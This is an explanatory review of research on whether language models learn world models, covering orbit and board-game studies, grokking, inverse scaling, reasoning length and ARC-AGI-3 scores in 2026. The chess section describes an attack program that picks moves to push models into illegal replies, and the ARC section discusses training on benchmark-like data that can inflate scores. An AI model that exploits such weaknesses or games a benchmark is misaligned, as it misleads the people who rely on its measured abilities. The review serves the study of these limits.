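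*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could go from predicting orbits to computing the forces behind them. A model with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, its results were poor, even for our own solar system.

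To see what law the model's answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

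The comparison somewhat favors that program, because a model that is given only positions has to infer the masses, and a light planet's mass barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied along the orbit. The model still failed, and it also failed in a version with just two bodies of similar mass.

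They also returned to Othello, fine-tuning models to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong in places but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The models often recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which is all they had been trained to do. In another experiment, models trained on a row of five positions, much like the street above, tended to treat the middle positions alike.

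Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Othello models don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks. In their made-up tasks, every board had a random label, and the model had to learn from 100 examples to give the same label to different move lists that led to the same board. Pretraining on Othello didn't help the transformer do this. On a more natural task, judging which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and an untrained one 75.4%. Pretraining evidently taught the network something useful about the board, but not a complete representation of it.

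### Many models that fit the same predictions

Predictions alone often don't determine what a model learns internally. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. For instance, a model that merges junctions B and C predicts legal next turns as well as one with the full map, so scoring models on next turns doesn't favour the full map.

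More data of the same kind won't help distinguish between two models that make the same predictions on all of it. Additional data can help if it includes rare cases where their predictions differ, as random walks through the streets do for models of a street map. Underspecification is therefore a form of the specification problem. It is harder to fix than a missing instruction because developers have to know which cases would distinguish the models.

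*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) first looked for an ordinary reason why the 2025 orbit model had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. After training, the tokens still gave only a rough map of space, with a linear read-out of position reaching an $R^2$ of 0.86. A model with such a rough map can't measure distance reliably, so it would have difficulty applying a law that depends on distance.

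Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, because small errors grow as the model builds on its own predictions. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training. Their models then predicted orbits better than models that used tokens, but still didn't represent Newton's force precisely.

What this kind of model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model that saw 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits, and the model that saw two had learned something closer to Newton's.

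A little algebra explains why two positions have this effect. If $x_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and the steps are a short time $\Delta t$ apart, then

$$x_{i+1} \approx 2x_i - x_{i-1} + a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees only $x_i$ and $x_{i-1}$ has everything it needs except the acceleration, so it has to compute that. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

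This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, which weakens the case for a general limitation. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and a researcher who didn't know it might not make that choice. The ellipse models also made better long-range predictions because they were less sensitive to noise, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have picked an ellipse model. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn how force depends on mass.

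### Chess against an opponent that wants illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity looked for failures more aggressively. They trained 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters, on six sets of games with four training objectives. An attacking program then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model played even one illegal move.

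The ordinary objective was to predict the next token, so the training data gave only the move that was played in each position. A second objective taught the model all the legal moves in each position. Each objective also had a version in which the model learned to report the board. The table gives the attack's success rates for three of these four training setups, with each token drawn from the model's four most likely tokens.

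| Training games | Next token | All legal moves | Next token and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.8% | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 78.7% | 98.1% | 81.5% |
| Lichess players, 16 million | 65.4% | 97.9% | 61.6% |

On ordinary test games, models trained on the three largest datasets played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. A model can therefore have a high average legal-move rate and still have weaknesses that an opponent can find in most games. The standard is severe, since one error in a long game counts as a failure and many human beginners would fail too, but a player with a complete model of the rules would pass.

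The attack succeeded less often, in just under 40% of games, when the Lichess model always played its most likely move. This lower rate depended on familiar openings. After 30 random moves by each side, the success rate rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on sensible games tends towards familiar positions in which it strongly prefers a few good moves, and that this can hide gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

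Training on random games didn't fix the problem, although training on random routes seemed to fix it for the taxi models. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model trained on ten million random games when that model played its most likely move. This is worse than the Lichess model's result even after 60 random moves. A model of random play gives many moves nearly equal probability, so a small error may be enough to make an illegal move the most likely.

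The researchers report a benefit from teaching all legal moves at once, but the final success rates in the table don't show one. This is partly because these models often succeeded until a game grew longer than any in their training data, which stopped at 150 moves, and then failed abruptly. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board, since the rules for moving a knight don't change at move 151. A simpler cause may be that networks of the GPT-2 type learn a separate set of numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts the numbers for places it doesn't reach.

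Training the models to report the board as well made almost no difference. When an attack targeted the board report of the Lichess version with this extra training, only 2.3% of the illegal moves it played were legal on the board it reported. So the report usually reflected the real position better than the move did. The system seems to have a world model that it doesn't use, which appears to conflict with Karvonen's result that changing the internal board changes the moves. However, Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the network's last layer, and the model may already have used the board in earlier layers to choose its move.

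### Predicting several turns at once

Another possible repair is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict the next several tokens from each point instead of only the next one. The model still generates one token at a time. Two routes that lead to the same place have the same possible continuations, so this training should encourage the model to represent them alike.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that multi-token prediction can also create false connections. They trained a very small model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which was on neither route. C and D both lead to E, so training for the destination blurred the difference between them. To counter this, they added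 two training terms. The first pulls the model's forecast of its future internal state towards the state it reaches when it reads the real route. The second ties the forecast to the token that actually comes next at that point.

They tested both methods on the Manhattan shortest-path data.

| Training | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
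| Next turn only | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Next eight turns | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Next eight turns, with added terms | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

The table shows that Zhong and colleagues' method slightly improved scores on compression and detours, but all the compression scores remain far below the 1.0 of a true map, and the models became worse at telling different places apart. These results support a much weaker claim than theirs, which is that the method effectively bridges the gap between tokens and internal states. Replacing shortest paths with random walks had raised compression from 0.10 to 0.50 and distinction to nearly 1. On this task, at least, changing the data helped far more than changing the objective, even allowing for the larger amount of data.

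### From small models to large ones

Each of these models learned from a single kind of sequence, whereas an LLM's training data also includes maps, rulebooks and physics textbooks. An LLM can also write out the position or run a program, which the taxi models couldn't do. The specialized models' failures show that accurate next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a complete world model, but they can't show how often a large reasoning model lacks one.

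Some direct evidence on LLMs, though old, comes from the 2024 study, in which Vafa and colleagues gave eight LLMs puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when the researchers gave it two different lists of clues that allowed the same seatings and asked whether further statements could be true, its judgements matched in only 21% of cases.

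That figure makes GPT-4 look less consistent than it was. Each case involved five further statements, and a single disagreement was enough to fail the case. If the judgements were independent, a model that agreed with itself on each statement 73% of the time would pass only 21% of cases, because $0.73^5 \approx 0.21$. Three people can sit in only six orders, so a current reasoning model could list them all and check each statement.

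General language training doesn't necessarily help a model learn a new world either. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments on real Othello games, five of the seven models did worse if they had first been trained on ordinary text. GPT-2's rate of illegal moves was 13.6% with that training and 5.6% without it. This is weak evidence against transfer from text because each square was represented by a new symbol, which the models had little chance to connect with any earlier training text about Othello.

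The orbit study included a small test of reasoning models that is closer to the car wash question. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the test at least partly measured whether the models would apply the law without being told that it was relevant. The test covered only five solar systems, and a prompt that named the quantity might have produced much better answers.

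## What larger size and longer training changed in controlled tests

The Manhattan models improved most when researchers trained them on different routes, so that result doesn't show what more training on the same kind of routes would have done. Comparing commercial releases can't settle this, because they change too many things at once. Researchers get clearer evidence by training a small model far past the usual stopping point or by comparing several sizes from one model family.

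### Grokking

Researchers first saw grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen cases, in small arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had small transformers fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock. Twice 49 is 98, which counts as 1, so 1 divided by 2 is 49. The model receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the symbols shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

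Power and colleagues trained a model on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of the training half right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the test half until 100,000 steps and became almost perfect there only at close to a million. Someone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the model could only memorise.

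The researchers deliberately made this example extreme by switching off weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training. On another table, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a model needed, compared with most other settings.

More training data also shortens the delay. On the same table, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to success by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappears, and the model improves on unseen cases while it learns the training set.

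For one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the model memorised its examples but did not learn to fill in the rest of the table, even when trained on 95% of it. But the researchers stopped most runs at 100,000 steps, when the division model had barely begun to improve. When a model has only memorised its examples, a forecaster can't tell whether it needs ten times more training or will never learn the rule.

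The delay also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tables like these.

### Two kinds of inference

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether very long training helps a model combine facts, which is closer to what an LLM has to do, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts about them. A model then had to chain two facts. For instance, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the model had to give 1964 as the birth year of Barack's wife without writing "Michelle" first.

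The training data contained all 40,000 facts. For 95% of them, it also included many examples that combined the fact with another. The remaining 5% appeared only on their own.

After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training set but had never got more than 9.2% of the new combinations right. After about 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new combinations of the 95% of facts it had also seen combined in training. It scored zero on combinations of the facts it had seen only on their own, and showed no sign of improvement after 2 million steps.

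The second kind of inference was comparison, such as working out which of two people is younger from their ages. The model again needed very long training, but this time the ability carried over to facts it had seen in training but never in a comparison.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal state with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. A transformer processes its input in a fixed series of stages called layers, and this one had eight. In composition questions, the lower layers looked up Barack's wife and the upper layers looked up Michelle's year of birth. The upper layers couldn't use facts stored in the lower layers, so they needed their own copy of the second fact. Training created that copy only for facts that appeared as the second half of some example. In comparison questions, the lower layers looked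 up both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact was enough.

Even before grokking, the middle of the network contained the right intermediate result, "Michelle", but it had little influence on the answer, much as in the LLMs that failed on the fruit grids. Its influence grew during the long training.

The researchers also give a plausible reason for the late change. One of their settings had 7.2 combined facts for each single fact in the 95%. Memorising everything would mean storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-stage method requires storing at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the researchers found that stronger weight decay made the change happen earlier.

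The ratio of combined facts to single facts mattered much more than the amount of data. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished learning its training set. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change what it learned. Increasing the model's size only reduced the number of training steps it needed.

We can learn only a limited amount about LLMs from grokking, because training for about 700,000 steps of 512 examples means more than 1,000 passes through the training set, whereas developers usually show an LLM most of its text a few times at most.

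 Waiting that long is rarely practical for a developer, and better examples do the same job sooner.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) confirmed this with transformers that reuse the same parameters in every layer, so both lookups can use the same stored facts. These models did learn to combine facts they had seen only in isolation, but it took about a million training steps. When the training set also included each of those facts in combination with others, 300,000 steps were enough, and the models used the same internal pathway to reach their answers.

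The ability to combine facts didn't fully extend to 2,000 new facts that He and colleagues taught their models after the main training. The models could often use a new fact straight away as the first half of a combination. When the new fact was the second half, they found the right intermediate entity but couldn't complete the combination without either another very long round of training or many more examples.

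On one of the training sets, accuracy on unseen cases jumped late in training, just as it does in grokking. But the model answered without going through the intermediate entity, and it couldn't combine new facts with old ones. So a late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned a general method.

### Larger models that did worse

Larger models are usually better at predicting text, but this can make them worse at tasks where the predictable answer is wrong. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won prizes. The organisers tested them on several families of models, across which the computing power used for training varied by a factor of more than 100,000.

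In a task called Memo Trap, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. In another task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model has to give its first digit. Larger models more often answered 3 instead of 4. In both tasks, the model repeats a familiar answer that the prompt has made wrong, which is the same kind of error as answering "the mother" to the altered surgeon riddle.

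Some other tasks contained an easier question that a model could answer instead of the real one. One task asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed, while larger ones had learned that a beagle is a dog and chose "dog", ignoring the "not". If this explanation is right, even larger models should account for the "not" and do better.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with Google's PaLM models. The largest used about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The largest model was often no better than the smallest even after a rise, so a rise didn't mean that PaLM had solved the task.

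These results are now dated. The most useful later retest is in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with different amounts of reasoning.

| Task | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 | 2025 models, as reasoning increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | fell, then rose slightly | worse than guessing | o3 and o4-mini improved, Claude got worse once it reasoned |
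| Redefined symbols | fell | not tested | Claude improved, the others stayed level |
| Choosing the informative fact | fell | did well | level |
| Logical inference (modus tollens) | fell, then rose | almost perfect | above 98% throughout |

The correct answer in the logic task is always "Yes", so the small models that scored near 100% may have just favoured that word. Memo Trap is stronger evidence that size alone can fail to help, because GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model.

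Changing the prompt also made a large difference. A single solved example stopped the steady decline on all four of PaLM's remaining tasks. When Wei and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning, accuracy on the logic task was nearly perfect at every size. The models evidently had abilities that the original prompts didn't bring out.

Reversals of this kind still occur among newer open models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists 115 benchmark problems on which larger models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. If the researchers chose them because the larger models did worse, some of the reversals will be due to chance, and the measured effect will be too large.

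### Pictures and video

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 language models that also process images, with between 1 billion and 76 billion parameters, on whether a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. (The classic example is pouring water into a taller glass.) Size accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 24% on control questions where the quantity did change. The researchers suspect that larger models are more inclined to answer that something changed.

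These models came from many developers and differed in more than size, which could hide a real benefit of scaling. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing five models from one family, Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models had to follow a winding path through a picture. Larger models did only modestly better, and their advantage shrank as the paths became more tightly wound.

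Video-generation models show a related pattern. According to *PhysWeep* (2026), Kang and colleagues found that these models succeed on physical situations like those in their training data but fall back on particular remembered cases in unfamiliar ones. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that newer video models do better when one physical law applies than when several apply in turn. For example, a ball's speed and direction after a collision determine how it then falls, and models tend to fail at carrying that state from one stage to the next.

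### Why common answers win

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for many of these errors. LLMs learn by predicting text, so they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. The paper tests this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Task given to GPT-4 | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
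| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely result) | 53% (unlikely result) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare variant) |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, a shift common on the internet. When the shift was 12, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31.

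Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model's partial decoding fits the correct sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common. The wrong sentence is then ten times more probable. If the model could decode every letter with certainty, the wrong sentence wouldn't fit at all, and it wouldn't matter how common it was. Better decoding therefore reduces the bias without the model having to unlearn which sentences are common.

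Reasoning should help because a model can decode one letter at a time. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy's retest with o1, found large improvements on many of the tasks, but o1 still did better on common cases than on rare ones. The paper concludes that training for reasoning can reduce a model's sensitivity to how common a case is but might not remove it. o1 is now two years old, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

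### How far one pass can go

There is also a theoretical reason to expect reasoning to help with state tracking more than size does. Each change to a situation turns the old state into a new one:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer passes information only upwards through its layers. If computing the new state after each change, such as a chess move, takes another layer, the model runs out of layers after a fixed number of changes.

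Some problems let a model combine steps instead of working through them one at a time. Suppose someone swaps three cups 64 times. Any two swaps in a row have the same effect as a single rearrangement, so a model can merge the 64 swaps into 32 rearrangements, then 16, and so on, until one is left after six rounds. Chess moves are harder to merge because the effect of a move like `Nf3` depends on a position the model hasn't worked out yet.

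Even when a shortcut exists, training may not find it. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) tested small transformers on tasks of this kind. On simple cycles, where only the total number of steps matters, they handled sequences as long as those in training but failed on longer ones. On rearrangements of three objects, where order matters, they learned the training sequences but failed on new ones. Two recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves at every step, remained correct over 1,000 steps on all the tasks.

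As models get larger, their layers increase much more slowly than their parameters. The largest Qwen3-VL model has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but its language part has only 94 layers, compared with 28. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes anything. Writing out intermediate states gets around this limit, because each written state becomes part of the input and the model can use all its layers again for the next change. A 28-layer model that writes out 100 intermediate positions can take far more steps in sequence than a 94-layer model that answers immediately.

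This fits the large gains that reasoning brought in chess. But the limit doesn't explain every failure. Karvonen's small models and the Othello networks tracked the board almost completely over dozens of moves without writing out intermediate steps, so a single pass can track quite a lot when doing so helps the model predict its training data.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can make models less accurate, and Gema and colleagues designed tasks to find out when. In the simplest, the model reads about an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematics, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

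In another version, the researchers made trivial questions look like famous puzzles. In one, they described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often began a complicated calculation, as if the question were the birthday paradox. o3 did better when the researchers added *more* irrelevant material, apparently because this made the puzzle harder to recognise.

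The largest drop was on the fruit question with five distracting sentences, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. Longer reasoning may not have caused this drop, because the researchers did not fix how long the model reasoned and only sorted its answers by length afterward. A model may write more because it is already having trouble with the question. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such drop.

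The same problem affects their results on logic puzzles, where a model must track many clues about who lives where. When models chose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate. When the reasoning budget was set for them, results were mixed, and o3-mini and o4-mini improved. Claude's decline on the fruit question is firmer evidence that longer reasoning can do harm, because it occurred under both conditions. On ordinary arithmetic tests and most of the old Inverse Scaling tasks, more reasoning either helped or made little difference.

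### Which errors fell

Increasing model size or training time alone reduced errors when the training data already covered the kind of case being tested. Doubling the size of Karvonen's chess models halved the number of illegal moves they made, and larger Qwen2.5 models were better at date arithmetic. Wang's transformers learned to combine familiar facts in new ways after very long training.

To combine facts that had only appeared separately, models needed different examples or a different design. On four of the Inverse Scaling tasks, they needed a better prompt at the sizes researchers tested. Reasoning greatly reduced their preference for common answers, and theory suggests that they will often also need written steps to track a long series of changes.

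Size made almost no difference to whether models recognised that a quantity stays the same, and little difference to how well they handled tightly wound paths. In several model families, larger models more often gave the answer to a famous question when asked one that only resembled it, and some reasoning models from 2025 still did this.

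## Unfamiliar games and simulated worlds: ARC-AGI and other tests of 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of games without stated rules or goals. The player has to work out how each new world behaves, so a model can't rely on a well-known answer, and a patch for a known question shouldn't help.

Between March and September, the best score on the hidden games rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, and to 99.9% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning. Models did much worse on two other 2026 tests, where they had to keep a simulated world running or write one down as a program.

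### What a player sees

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. No text explains what the keys do. A model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should win, and has to learn the rest by trial and error.

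Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and leave out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". The designers also checked that games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

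The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

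ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

Playing well also takes exploration, planning and a good guess at the goal, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model lacked a world model. The recorded runs are more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the two models' reasoning with a written solution for each public game. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* summarises some of the errors. Claude finished the first level of one game in 37 steps on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its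 character, then failed the next level, which required matching shapes precisely. In another game it correctly worked out that movements were mirrored, but made up a rule about drilling on the following level. These are world-model failures in a strict sense, because Claude was wrong about the rules for how the game's state changes.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface and no tools. According to the April revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on hidden games at the March release, the best of four models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

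The early figures may be slightly too low. Starting with Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed its prompt to invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. According to its posts, copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, it did not re-test the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But nearly all of the rise came after this change.

The way models played also changed. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, gives the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces.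 Astra was tracking the game's state in writing, much as a reasoning model writes out a chess position before it moves.

Leading models mostly either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

### Why the same model scored 99.9%

An LLM remembers nothing between requests except what the harness sends back to it. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness sends back the model's visible replies, including any notes, but discards the private reasoning behind them after each action. When OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each.

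OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with that reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

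In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the hidden games with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The ARC Prize leaderboard now labels the two kinds of results separately.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
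| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which fits OpenAI's explanation. A model without private reasoning can think only in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private and lose it after the move. This would account for the result, though ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation.

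Most of Astra's shortfall at 62.7% therefore came from the harness. The adapter only lets Astra reuse its own earlier thoughts and supplies no facts about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. The human testers also remembered their own thinking from one move to the next, whereas using the standard harness is more like playing with amnesia and a notepad. ARC Prize defends this condition by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That ability is fair to test, but a model can lack it and still be able to form a world model.

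Better memory alone would not have been enough. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Astra scored higher than that on the hidden games without either setting. But much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, a comparison that mixes the effects of a better model and a better harness. TNW explains the problem in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits to having made the same comparison.

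One reason for caution about Astra's records is that the games are small and closed, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. ARC Prize makes this point and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that the records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. This is a weaker reason for caution, because it doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the adapter and doesn't explain the 62.7%.

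### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers could also have prepared their models for this kind of test. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks.

In ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), although developers had greatly scaled up LLMs by then. The reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, solved 24% of them. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. LLMs without reasoning were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1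 in March 2026, so reasoning appears to have mattered more than size.

But there is evidence that models had become familiar with the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. Its training data evidently included ARC data, though not necessarily the hidden answers. A developer can also have a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same type, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. Doing this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the hidden ones would differ little from those in training.

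For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules. This protects well against memorised solutions, apart from a small risk that games leak when ARC Prize sends them to a company's servers. But hiding games can't stop a developer from training on thousands of invented games in the same format. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this with Astra, which scored eight times as high as a model released two months earlier.

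Even if OpenAI did, the result would be more than a patch. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in games whose rules it had to discover. Training that produces this result has taught a model to work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small grid worlds. It would support the specification problem, since developers would have asked for an ability and got it. Hidden grid games can't show whether the ability extends to worlds that aren't grids.

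Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, has since claimed that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with ordinary file and code tools and that an NVIDIA harness scored 100%. If those scores are from the public games, they are weak evidence of performance on new ones. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

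### Keeping a world running

In ARC-AGI-3, a program runs the world and the model only plays in it. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a role closer to a game master's. The model receives a story in instalments and has to make each event happen in a simulated world by sending commands. An engine stores the state and rejects malformed commands, but it doesn't add anything the model leaves out.

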